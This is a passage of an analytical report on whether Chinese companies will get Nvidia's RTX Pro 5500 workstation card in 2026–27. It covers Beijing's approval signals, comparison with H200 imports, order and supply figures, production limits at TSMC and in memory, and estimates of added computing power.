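|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | Data-centre accelerator | Workstation card |
| US licence | Required; about ten companies cleared by May 2026 | Apparently not required |
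| Chinese agency | MIIT and the Ministry of Commerce, with conditions set by the NDRC | MIIT; no other agency's view is known |
| Form of approval | Purchase approvals in January, then case-by-case import approvals | Stated intention to approve |
| Companies | ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in the first January report; ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips | Some of the companies that MIIT asked, not named |
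| Volumes | More than 400,000 approved; about 10,000 delivered to each of several companies | None known to be approved; more than three million ordered |
| Conditions | Training preferred over inference; most chips to stay in Hong Kong | None known |
| Time from approval to delivery | More than six months for the first 20,000 | No approval known; commercial deliveries expected from early 2027 |

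### Which differences make RTX Pro 5500 deliveries more likely?

The RTX Pro 5500's clearest advantage over the H200 is that Nvidia can probably sell it without an American licence, so buyers would avoid the tariff, the volume limits and the months of waiting for BIS.

The RTX Pro 5500 still needs consent from Beijing, which was the main obstacle for the H200 from May 2026 onwards. American terms delayed the H200 in the first months of that year.

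Stan and Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia may be able to fill only a small fraction of the orders. That shortfall may make Beijing's consent easier to get. Beijing has let in tens of thousands of Nvidia chips at a time but refused to admit hundreds of thousands. If early deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 are small, officials can allow them without deciding whether to accept millions.

The card's lower performance could also make approval easier, since officials who worry about dependence on American technology may object less to a card with under a third of the H200's memory bandwidth. But under Beijing's July terms, officials were willing to admit H200s for training because Chinese chips could not match them, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference. Chinese companies plan to use the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, so approving it would conflict with that preference unless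 Beijing has relaxed it since July.

The size of the orders is a poor predictor of delivery. Companies had asked for more than two million H200s by January and received very few. The shortage of computing power does not guarantee delivery either, because companies were already short of it when the H200s began piling up in Hong Kong.

MIIT's involvement is encouraging but does not guarantee quick approval. The ministry reportedly took part in approving H200 purchases too, and the NDRC still reviewed every server order. If the NDRC does the same for servers with RTX Pro 5500s, a buyer could have MIIT's support and still wait months.

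The agency could also apply the Hong Kong condition again. One million RTX Pro 5500s, the number ByteDance was considering, would draw up to 600 megawatts. That is slightly more than Hong Kong's entire data-centre capacity, so an approval on those terms would be of very little use to ByteDance.

### When does an approval become a sale?

The January approval was a poor guide to sales. HotHardware had estimated the approved purchases at $12 billion to $16 billion, but by October Nvidia had earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips in China, at most a fifth of that estimate.

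The September signal resembles officials' remarks in July more than the formal-sounding approval in January. In both July and September, officials told companies that permission was likely but did not grant it. The July remarks led to deliveries within about a month, much faster than the January approval. This suggests that Beijing can be sincere when it signals approval, and that imports can follow soon after.

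But ByteDance and Tencent received only 20,000 chips between them, though officials had spoken of up to 200,000. If Beijing handles the RTX Pro 5500 the same way, companies will get some cards on the mainland in 2027, but far fewer than the three million they ordered.

A company named in a report is also not necessarily among the first to receive chips. Alibaba was named in both the January and July reports, but ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips.

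Nvidia's forecasts are an imperfect guide to its sales in China. In late August it assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products there for the following quarter, even though it had begun shipping H200s to China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion worth. Nvidia may forecast zero only because it does not want to promise investors money that depends on Chinese officials. Kress's statement in November that shipments had stopped is much stronger evidence, because it describes what the company was doing.

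Revenue is better evidence than an approval or a forecast, but it does not show where a chip ended up. Nvidia has traditionally grouped Hong Kong with mainland China in its accounts, so revenue from a sale to ByteDance could come from chips in use in Beijing or in storage in Hong Kong.

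## Why might Beijing allow these purchases while promoting Chinese chips?

Beijing has given no public reason for the approval signal. The closest thing to an official explanation came in July 2026, when Chinese officials were preparing to admit some H200s, a different Nvidia chip. An embassy spokesperson said China wanted "mutual benefit and win-win outcomes through cooperation" with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The statement is general enough to accompany either an approval or a refusal.

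Outsiders therefore have to infer the motive from what Beijing did and what Chinese companies needed. There are five plausible explanations, and more than one could be true:

- Chinese AI companies are short of computing power.
- Chinese chipmakers can't make enough chips.
- A card suited to inference does less harm to Chinese chipmakers than a training chip would.
- Asking each buyer for its plans lets the ministry ration imports.
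- The signal was part of a thaw with Washington.

### What the self-reliance policy costs

China has tried for more than a decade to depend less on foreign chips. The government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and added a third round of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The effort became more urgent in May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Many Chinese technology companies then realised they could lose access to a chip or an operating system overnight, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026).

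Chipmakers need customers as well as money, because engineers find many of a chip's faults only when customers run it at scale. In an open market, few Chinese companies would have chosen a domestic AI chip over Nvidia's. Beijing has therefore restricted purchases of Nvidia chips while funding Chinese ones. Its firmest restriction came in 2025, when it told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D.

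Beijing's push for Chinese chips leaves AI developers with fewer chips and makes their engineers spend time adapting software to unfamiliar ones. Beijing also wants those developers to keep up with American companies, so its two aims conflict as long as Chinese chips are scarce or hard to use.

Letting in Nvidia chips also carries a risk for Beijing, because Washington can later cut off chips that Chinese companies have come to rely on. Hsiao (2026), in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, argued that even July's plan to admit a small number of H200s could affect this balance between American leverage and Chinese self-reliance.

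### Are AI companies short of computing power?

Liu linked the September signal to Chinese AI companies that "strain for enough computing power to run their chatbots and agents". Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software. They usually need much more inference than chatbots, because the model runs at every step and has to take account of its earlier work.

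The best evidence that a shortage can change officials' minds comes from the H200. Sources on Chinese chip policy rarely discuss the government's reasons, but two unnamed people told The Information in July that soaring demand had helped persuade the authorities to allow some purchases of the chip. People in the industry also saw July's plan as a practical response to a worsening shortage and long-lasting American controls, according to *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026).

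Prices also show that the shortage was real. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking roughly three times as much for an H200 server as they had a year earlier.

But a shortage doesn't explain why Beijing would favour this card. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November, and each can read its memory more than three times as fast as an RTX Pro 5500. If officials mainly wanted to relieve the shortage, they could have let those chips into the mainland. They may have objected to the H200 in particular. They may also have treated the two chips more alike than it seems, since MIIT had only said it intended to approve the RTX Pro 5500.

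The shortage has worsened since September. In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad. Within weeks, the restrictions had put the AI developer Z.AI behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its competitor Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

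These events came too late to explain the signal, but they give Beijing more reason to follow through on it. The RTX Pro 5500 would help only partly, because companies rented the overseas chips largely to train advanced models, which this card does poorly.

### Why can't Chinese chipmakers fill the gap?

Huawei says it cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand in China. Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company was limiting sales abroad for this reason, 정 reported. Companies have reason to advertise strong demand, but Huawei also had some reason not to mention a shortage, because it supports the case for letting Nvidia in.

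Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, argued in July that China might allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chips because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon (Feng 2026, *Game-changer?*). Analysts told Feng that the purchases would give Chinese chipmakers time to develop better products.

Full output figures for 2026 are not yet available, but earlier plans indicate the rough scale of Chinese production. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C, then its leading AI chip, in 2026. That December, Bloomberg reported that Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, planned to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026. The two plans total about 1.1 million chips, while ByteDance alone was considering buying a million Nvidia cards. The comparison is rough because one 910C does more work than one RTX Pro 5500 and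 Huawei also makes other Ascend chips.

Manufacturing is one limit on China's AI chip output. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, makes many of China's most advanced AI chips, but export controls prevent it from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print very fine patterns. SMIC has to print those patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that only about 20 percent of the best chips SMIC made for Cambricon worked.

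Memory supply also limits how many AI chips China can make. Most leading AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of connected memory chips. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies are still learning to make it in large quantities. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, could produce enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, at most half of the number Huawei planned. Huawei would need to make the rest with stockpiled foreign memory or the memory it has designed for its newer Ascend 950 chips.

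The November rule also made it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and generally steered the designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for a competitive AI chip. Four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, but that domestic production could not keep up with demand.

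Beijing could approve the purchases without abandoning its chipmakers, because their output is limited by memory supply and SMIC's manufacturing capacity. An RTX Pro 5500 comes with its own GDDR7 memory and uses none of SMIC's capacity. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, buying Nvidia cards does not reduce Huawei's sales this year.

This explanation fits the timing less well. Chinese chipmakers were expected to produce more in 2026 than in 2025, so Beijing should have been more welcoming to Nvidia in 2025, but it was stricter then. One possible reason is that demand grew even faster than supply, especially with the spread of AI agents. Officials may also have overestimated Chinese chips in 2025, when they reportedly concluded that the chips performed about as well as those Nvidia made for China.

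### Does an inference card do less harm to Huawei?

Beijing might see the RTX Pro 5500 as a small threat to Chinese chipmakers because the card is a poor choice for large training runs. A company that bought it to run a chatbot would still need other chips to train its models, and Huawei could compete to supply them. This is an inference from the card's design, and no source has reported officials giving this reason.

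In the July terms for the H200, Chinese officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. Approving the RTX Pro 5500 would go against that preference, because it would compete with Huawei's and Cambricon's chips for inference work.

July's terms included another restriction that would matter even more for the RTX Pro 5500. Kwon reported that companies could use H200s to process only publicly available data, not sensitive material such as Chinese customers' information. A company can train a model largely on public text, but a chatbot has to process whatever its users type. If officials applied the same rule to the RTX Pro 5500, ByteDance could hardly use it to run a chatbot. Either officials planned different terms for this card, or the terms would interfere with companies' plans for it.

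Price also weakens the argument. The RTX Pro 5500's reported price in China is close to that of Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which has more memory and slightly higher bandwidth on paper. A buyer who could get either would therefore choose mainly on software, where Nvidia has a large advantage.

That advantage comes from CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools and ready-made code for its GPUs, which developers have built AI software around for years. To move a model to a Huawei chip, engineers may have to rewrite the small programs that do its heaviest calculations, then check that it still gives correct answers quickly. *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) makes the same point in its title. Even an article in China's state-run Global Times, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), acknowledged that domestic chips had faced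 "high barriers and slow returns" when adapting to software tuned for CUDA.

Nvidia cards can therefore hurt Huawei even while Huawei is selling all its chips. If ByteDance installs hundreds of thousands of RTX Pro 5500s, its engineers will keep writing software for CUDA, and Huawei will find it harder to persuade them to switch when it has more chips to sell.

### DeepSeek shows that Huawei's chips can do the work

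On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes it as production code, meaning that DeepSeek uses it to serve customers. DeepSeek said the system was already handling heavy user traffic, and that this had proved new Chinese chips could provide inference to the highest standard.

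The reported speeds are good. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds with prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The model then wrote about 138 tokens a second for a single user. The wait was probably this short because the system had already processed and stored most of each prompt, as often happens in long conversations.

These results come from the Ascend 950DT, which has much faster memory than the 950PR, the Huawei chip closest in price to Nvidia's card. They therefore do not show whether the 950PR or Nvidia's card would serve users better.

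DeepSeek also has unusually skilled engineers and strong reasons to work with Huawei. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) described a trade in which Huawei supplies hardware that DeepSeek could not otherwise get, while DeepSeek shows that the chips can run leading models. They expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. Other companies may need longer, although DeepSeek has saved them some work by publishing its code.

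If Huawei's best chips can run a popular model well, Chinese companies need Nvidia's card because they cannot get enough domestic chips or because changing their software would take time, not because domestic chips are incapable of inference. DeepSeek's announcement therefore makes it more likely that Beijing is allowing the purchases because domestic chips are in short supply. It also gives Beijing less reason to keep approving imports once Huawei can make more chips.

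### What did investors think?

On 28 September, the first trading day after Liu's report, shares in several Chinese chip companies fell. Cambricon lost 5.7 percent and SMIC lost 3.7 percent. Moore Threads fell the most of the three, by 6.3 percent. It designs GPUs for both graphics and AI, and its products are the most similar to a workstation card.

The table sets these falls beside later moves in Chinese chip shares.

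| Date in 2026 | News | Share moves |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Report that Beijing might allow the RTX Pro 5500 | SMIC down 3.7%, Cambricon down 5.7%, Moore Threads down 6.3% |
| Late October | Strong results from Cambricon and Hygon, another Chinese chip designer, during a wider technology sell-off | AI chip shares down |
| 13 November | Nvidia's chief executive resigns, and investors expect tighter US controls | Cambricon heading for a weekly gain of about 22%, Hygon about 7% |
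| 2 December | DeepSeek releases its software for Huawei chips | Several Huawei-linked companies rise by the daily limit |

Shares in Chinese chipmakers fell in September, when Nvidia seemed likely to sell more in China, and rose in November, when it seemed likely to sell less. But shares in the AI developers Z.AI and MiniMax fell in November because investors feared that they would lose access to American chips, according to China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026). Beijing has to manage this conflict between the interests of Chinese chipmakers and those of their customers.

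Other share moves are harder to interpret. Ge (2026) reported in *Chart of the Day* that chip shares fell in October despite strong results because investors worried about the returns on AI spending. According to Chu, two of the Huawei-linked companies whose shares rose on 2 December had hit the daily limit for the fifth trading day in a row, so their rise began before DeepSeek's announcement.

The September falls in share prices also include the effects of whatever else moved the market that day. At most, they show that investors expected Nvidia's card to take business from Chinese companies at some point. If Chinese chipmakers were already selling all they could make, investors were probably thinking about later years, when supply might catch up and Nvidia's presence could hold down prices. Share prices cannot show why the ministry sent its signal or how many cards it meant to allow.

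### Is the ministry rationing imports?

Officials could use the answers to MIIT's questions about quantities and uses to approve part of each request, favour certain companies or uses, and require buyers to order Chinese chips as well.

Beijing has handled the H200 in much the same way. In January, officials told Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to prepare their orders and planned to encourage them to buy some domestic chips as a condition of approval, according to Advisor Perspectives' *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). Reuters reported that officials had told companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary. Officials had also discussed tying each H200 purchase to a set ratio of Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*. In August, officials allowed in about 10,000 H200s for each of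 two companies.

A strict ratio would be hard to apply to the RTX Pro 5500. If the ministry required one Chinese AI chip for every Nvidia card, ByteDance would need a million Chinese chips to buy a million cards. That is nearly as many as all the Ascend 910C and Cambricon chips planned for 2026. The ministry would have to set a much lower ratio, count promises of future purchases, or approve far fewer cards.

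No report says that MIIT attached a domestic purchase requirement to the RTX Pro 5500. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance plan to spend more on Chinese chips in 2027, but Reuters' sources attributed this to the new American restrictions. Tencent could shift up to half of its Nvidia budget, which covers purchases and rentals, to Chinese suppliers, according to the report AsiaOne carried. It may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs, while Alibaba plans to spend more on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Both companies have reasons to buy Chinese chips without any instruction from the ministry.

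Rationing also explains how Beijing would control the purchases better than why it would allow them. Officials could have used the same answers to refuse every request, so they must have had another reason to let cards in. But rationing does explain why they might consider that safe. In August, James reported that Chinese chips had already cornered the domestic market. If so, a controlled number of Nvidia cards would do little immediate damage.

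### Was the signal connected to Xi's visit to the United States?

Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the same month Nvidia launched the card and the ministry reportedly contacted buyers. 三立新聞網 asked in its headline whether the signal was progress from the meeting between Trump and Xi. Beijing could have meant the approvals as a friendly gesture to an American company. It had reportedly approved H200 purchases during Jensen Huang's visit to China in January.

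The US trade representative said that chip controls were not discussed, which counts against a formal deal. But "chip controls" usually means American export rules, and the signal concerned Chinese permission to import. Beijing could also have made a gesture without discussing it.

The sales schedule explains the timing without the visit, which is a better reason for doubt. Nvidia launched the card in mid-September and companies reportedly had to order by the end of the month, so a ministry that wanted to influence those orders had to act in September anyway. Earlier diplomacy is also a poor guide to Beijing's decisions, since the May summit did not lead to large H200 shipments soon afterwards and Beijing relaxed its position in July without a summit.

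Approving the RTX Pro 5500 would also be an odd concession to Washington. Unlike licensed H200 sales, sales of this card would apparently earn the US government no tariff. Releasing the H200s in Hong Kong would have been a more visible concession and might have led to further sales subject to the tariff. MIIT reportedly gave its message to Chinese companies in private, so American officials might never have heard of it.

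Xi's visit may still have had a small effect. Officials are probably less likely to block an American product while their leader is trying to improve relations with Washington. But so far the only evidence for a connection is that the visit and the signal happened close together.

### Which explanation has the best evidence?

From strongest to weakest, the explanations rank as follows:

1. Chinese AI companies lack computing power. High prices and large orders show the shortage, and two people said that demand had influenced officials' decision on the H200. The chips held in Hong Kong are the main evidence against it.
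2. Chinese chipmakers cannot supply enough. Huawei's chairman said so publicly in the month of the signal, and there are clear causes in manufacturing and memory. It ranks slightly lower because no source has described it as the ministry's reason for favouring this card.
3. The ministry wants to ration imports and protect domestic sales. Its handling of the H200 supports this, but no quota or purchase requirement is known for the RTX Pro 5500.
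4. The signal was part of a thaw with Washington. The timing fits, but the card's launch and the order deadline explain it equally well.
5. An inference card is less threatening to Chinese chipmakers. In July officials wanted to reserve inference for Chinese chips, and in 2025 they blocked a card with the same memory and bandwidth.

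## How many cards were ordered, and how many can Nvidia deliver?

Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than ten million RTX Pro 5500s by early December 2026. Nvidia planned to make about six million over the next one to two years, and buyers in China expected to receive only tens of thousands by early 2027.

### The October orders

Three unnamed people gave Reuters the figures it published on 20 October. Two said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each, or more than $35 billion in total. Two also said that orders from all customers in China had passed six million cards.

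All three said Nvidia had warned that it could not guarantee it would fill the orders. The evidence for the supply is weaker than the evidence for the orders, because only one said that partners might get 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for, and only one said that Nvidia could make no more than three million cards worldwide in 2027.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about half of the six million cards. Few of the other buyers are known. Tansun Technology disclosed an order for 20,000 cards, and it would take 150 orders of that size to make up the other three million. Large unnamed companies, server makers and distributors that buy cards for their customers probably placed many of the remaining orders. If Alibaba ordered cards directly and a server maker ordered more to build machines for Alibaba, the total could include the same demand twice.

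The warning about 5 to 10 percent may not apply equally to all buyers. Reuters' source said Nvidia had warned "partners", which usually means server makers and distributors, while 권 said Nvidia had warned some of its customers. A company as large as ByteDance might get a better share than a small distributor.

### From six million to ten million

Bloomberg reported in early November that Chinese companies would receive "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" of the cards over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware. It valued the orders at $70 billion, or about 6.4 million cards at $11,000 each.

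Orders grew very little in two weeks, from about $68 billion to $70 billion. The $68 billion was the value of the six million cards that all Chinese customers had ordered by October. Tom's Hardware reported a rise from $35 billion, but that October figure covered only three companies.

Orders grew much faster over the following month. 정, citing The Information, put Chinese orders at more than ten million on 3 December. At $11,000 each, ten million cards would cost $110 billion, slightly more than Nvidia earned from data-centre products worldwide in the quarter that ended in October.

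Two developments in November could have increased real demand. The United States restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, so they needed more computing power at home. Companies also found in early tests that they could use the card for training, according to three people with direct knowledge cited in Liu's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*. A company that had ordered cards only for inference might then have wanted more.

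### Do the supply figures agree?

Sources have given at least five figures for supply, and they cover different periods and different groups of buyers.

| Source | Supply | Period | Cards for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, September | 500,000 a quarter for China | From late December 2026 at the earliest | 2 million a year |
| Reuters, October | 5 to 10 percent of requests | Not stated | 300,000 to 600,000, if orders are 6 million |
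| Reuters, October | At most 3 million worldwide | 2027 | Not stated |
| Bloomberg, November | Roughly 1 percent of orders | The next few months | About 60,000 |
| 정, December | 6 million in total | One to two years | Not stated |

Bloomberg's figure is the lowest partly because it covers the shortest time. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) put the period at four months, which would end in early March. Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026), a Spanish news agency report, also limited the 1 percent to the coming months and described it as the share Chinese AI developers expected to receive. Both reports are consistent with Nvidia delivering 60,000 cards by March and several hundred thousand by the end of the year.

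But the September and November figures conflict. At 500,000 cards a quarter from late December, Chinese buyers would have more than 300,000 by early March, about five times as many as Bloomberg reported. The November figure is more believable because it is more recent and because Nvidia had by then told customers not to expect commercial deliveries before the first quarter of 2027.

If the warning about 5 to 10 percent covers all of 2027, China would get 300,000 to 600,000 cards that year, far below September's rate of two million. But 500,000 cards is about 8 percent of six million, so Nvidia may have been describing only its first full quarter of deliveries. The two reports would then agree, and companies would get more cards later in the year.

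The shorter period also fits better with Nvidia's reported production limit. Buyers outside China have little reason to choose a card with its memory speed limited to just below an American export threshold when they can buy the faster RTX Pro 6000 or a data-centre accelerator. If Nvidia makes close to three million RTX Pro 5500s in 2027, most should go to China, which would fill far more than 10 percent of the orders. But three million was a maximum, and Nvidia may plan to make many fewer.

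December's plan for six million cards fits this ceiling if Nvidia takes two years to make them. If Nvidia makes them all in one year, it has roughly doubled its plans since October. Neither figure includes a share for China, and ten million orders would exceed the supply even if every card went to China.

### What limits production?

The most direct limit on deliveries is the supply of GB202 chips, which the RTX Pro 5500, RTX 5090 and RTX Pro 6000 all use. The RTX Pro 5500 competes most directly with the RTX 5090 for these chips, because both cards can use ones with too many faults for the RTX Pro 6000.

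Nvidia has a strong reason to favour the RTX Pro 5500 over the RTX 5090. It can charge about $11,400 for a card whose chip would otherwise go into a gaming card with a launch price of $1,999. The new card's extra memory adds to its cost, but probably by far less than the difference in price.

TSMC makes the chips on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. About 70 chips of the GB202's size fit on each wafer, so three million cards would take at least 43,000 wafers, and ten million would take more than 140,000. TSMC's largest plants can each process more than 100,000 wafers a month. One plant could therefore make the chips for three million cards in a few weeks if it made nothing else, but Nvidia and other customers have already reserved that capacity for other products.

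Stan reported that two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia, from 2027, to use much of its TSMC capacity for Rubin, its next platform for large data centres. TSMC declined to comment.

Prices may explain why Nvidia would do this. A wafer of GB202 chips could bring in about $800,000 as RTX Pro 5500s. The H200 uses a slightly larger chip and sells for about $27,000 in China, so a wafer of H200 chips could bring in about $1.7 million. Neither figure is adjusted for faulty chips, and the H200 also needs expensive memory. Rubin is much newer and should earn more per wafer than the H200.

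The RTX Pro 5500's GB202 chip uses a process from TSMC's five-nanometre family, while Rubin's main chips use a newer three-nanometre process, so the two compete for only some of TSMC's equipment. But TSMC can convert some five-nanometre equipment to three-nanometre work, so strong demand for Rubin can still reduce the supply of older chips. The RTX Pro 5500 has the advantage of not needing the advanced packaging that joins an accelerator to its HBM, a step that has often held up production of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

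Memory could also limit production. If each card has 28 memory modules, as TechRadar reported, three million cards would need 84 million modules. The companies that make GDDR7 also make HBM and ordinary computer memory, and can shift some production to whichever earns the most. Memory has become expensive since late 2025, which suggests that Nvidia would struggle to get much more at short notice. Reuters' sources mentioned only TSMC's capacity, so it is unclear whether chips or memory would run out first.

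Nvidia also could not have responded quickly to October's orders. A wafer usually spends around three months in the factory, and then other companies package the chips and assemble the cards. Wafers that Nvidia ordered in late October would become finished cards in February at the earliest. This delay alone could explain why buyers expected so few cards by early March.

### Did companies order more than they wanted?

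Buyers who expect a shortage have a reason to exaggerate their needs. Suppose Nvidia has 600,000 cards and ten companies each want 100,000. If they all order what they want and Nvidia divides the cards in proportion to the orders, each company gets 60,000. If one company orders 180,000 instead, it gets the 100,000 it wanted and the others get about 56,000 each.

The other nine then have a reason to do the same. If all ten order 180,000, each gets 60,000 again, but reported demand has risen from 1 million to 1.8 million.

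Chinese orders rose from about six million cards to more than ten million after the press reported Nvidia's warning. Companies may also have ordered more because they expected MIIT to cut their requests.

The orders are also very large compared with past purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* described a Chinese market flooded with export-compliant chips, and the orders for this one card, at ten million, are ten times as large. The gap is smaller after adjusting for performance. The H20, the main export-compliant chip of recent years, has almost three times the memory bandwidth of an RTX Pro 5500, so ten million of the new cards have about the same total bandwidth as 3.5 million H20s.

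A company that received too many cards could probably resell them. 권 reported that the price of the discontinued RTX Pro 6000D had doubled in China. If it doubled from the 2025 price of about $7,000, that card now costs about $14,000. It has the same memory and bandwidth as the RTX Pro 5500, which companies agreed to buy for $11,400. Over-ordering might therefore be profitable if the price stayed that high after millions of similar cards arrived.

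Nvidia could discourage buyers from exaggerating their orders by requiring large deposits, or by allocating cards according to past purchases or whether a buyer has a data centre ready. It has not published its method. A company that ordered a million cards with no right to cancel would also risk more than $11 billion.

Nvidia's plan to make six million cards suggests it believes many of the orders are real. It has reason to be careful, because it took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after Washington restricted the H20. But unsold RTX Pro 5500s would be a smaller risk, since Nvidia could sell them to workstation buyers elsewhere or use the spare GB202 chips in gaming cards.

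Chinese companies would probably buy far fewer than ten million cards if they could get them all at once. Their demand could still easily exceed what Nvidia can deliver in 2027, so production plans are a better basis than orders for estimating how many cards will reach China.

### Weimob's plan

Smaller buyers' plans are easier to assess because they specify how the cards will be used. Weimob, a Chinese company that provides online shops and marketing tools to merchants, plans to buy about 5,000 RTX Pro 5500s for its own computing cluster, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). The cards would cost about $57 million at the October price and fill 625 eight-card servers.

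Weimob wants the cluster for tools that make images, short marketing videos and other content. The card should suit this work better than it suits chatbots, because image and video models usually do many calculations for each number they read from memory, so the card's modest memory bandwidth matters less. Merchants can also wait a minute for a video, whereas chatbot users expect an immediate answer.

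The company plans to lease its spare capacity to other businesses through a subsidiary, Shanghai Weimeng Intelligent Computing Information Technology, so it has a reason to buy more cards than it needs for its own merchants. It will consider expanding the cluster later.

Weimob cautioned that the results would depend on chip supply and delivery times, among other things. If Nvidia filled 5 to 10 percent of Weimob's order, Weimob would get 250 to 500 cards. Those could still run a useful service for merchants, but would leave little to lease out.

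### Gaming cards get more expensive

In October 2026, DoNews found some Chinese sellers asking 57,000 yuan (about $8,500) for an RTX 5090. That is more than four times the card's American launch price and more than double what grey-market sellers in China had charged a year earlier.

Orders for the RTX Pro 5500 may have contributed to higher RTX 5090 prices. Sellers who knew Nvidia would want more GB202 chips for the workstation card could raise their prices in advance, expecting fewer RTX 5090s. AI companies that could not get enough workstation cards might also buy gaming cards for smaller models.

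But the new card can't be the only cause of the increase. Commercial deliveries had not begun, memory had become more expensive, and Chinese companies had been short of computing power for months. The US also restricts exports of the RTX 5090 to China, so its price there includes whatever smugglers and other middlemen charge for the risk.

Prices could rise or fall in 2027. If Nvidia delivers hundreds of thousands of RTX Pro 5500s, AI companies may stop competing with gamers for the RTX 5090. If it shifts chips from gaming cards to workstation cards but sells most of the workstation cards outside China, Chinese gamers would have fewer cards to buy and just as much competition for them.

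### What did Nvidia tell investors?

Nvidia's November results and forecast do not help much in estimating RTX Pro 5500 sales. The results covered a quarter that ended before any commercial deliveries of the card to China. The forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 left out only licensed Hopper sales in China. Nvidia has traditionally reported workstation cards separately from data-centre products, so even a forecast of no data-centre revenue from China might not cover such cards.

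Early sales would add little to Nvidia's revenue. At the October price, 60,000 cards would bring in about $680 million, less than 1 percent of its quarterly data-centre revenue, and some of that money would come after January.

The table shows how much Nvidia would earn from China in 2027 at different levels of supply, using the same price.

| Cards delivered in China in 2027 | Revenue for the year | Average per quarter |
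|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | $3.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 600,000 | $6.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 2 million | $22.8 billion | $5.7 billion |

Even 600,000 cards would bring in less per quarter than the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from licensed chips in China between August and October 2026. The RTX Pro 5500 would become a major source of revenue only if Nvidia delivered cards at roughly the rate reported in September. The results for February to April 2027, which Nvidia would normally publish in late May, are the first that could show this.

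### Had any cards reached China by early December?

As of 5 December 2026, no commercial deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500 in China were publicly known. Nvidia had told customers to expect samples that month, so a few cards may have arrived. Companies usually receive only enough samples to test their servers and software.

Chinese companies had reportedly already linked large numbers of the cards, which is difficult to reconcile with this schedule. ByteDance may have received an unusually large early batch, or companies may have done some of the work on other desktop cards they already owned. Liu's summary refers more generally to Nvidia chips "made for desktop computers", and The Information tagged the article with both the RTX Pro 5500 and the RTX Pro 6000, though 정 named only the RTX Pro 5500 as the card in the tests. If some of the work used the RTX Pro 6000, the results would still be a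 reasonable guide to the RTX Pro 5500, because both use the GB202 design and have equally slow links between cards.

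## How much computing power would the purchases add, and should the US allow them?

A million RTX Pro 5500s would add about as much computing power as 300,000 to 450,000 H200s. That is at least two-thirds of what Huawei planned to get from its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The roughly 60,000 cards that buyers expected by early March 2027 would add only about a quarter as much computing power as one large Huawei data centre has. The case for stopping the sales therefore depends heavily on how many cards Nvidia can deliver.

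### Totals for 60,000, 500,000 and a million cards

Bloomberg's estimate of near-term deliveries gives the smallest of these totals. Half a million is the quarterly supply The Information reported in September, and a million is the order ByteDance was considering. The calculations assume that:

- Each card does 600 to 900 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The lower figure is more likely in China, because a faster card would exceed the American limit on computing power.
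- Each card reads its memory at 1,398 GB/s and draws 600 watts.
- Processors, fans and networking add 30 percent to the cards' power. Cooling and electrical losses add another 25 percent to that total.
- An H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and reads its memory at 4,800 GB/s.
- All the cards are installed and run at full speed.

| | 60,000 cards | 500,000 cards | 1 million cards |
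|---|---|---|---|
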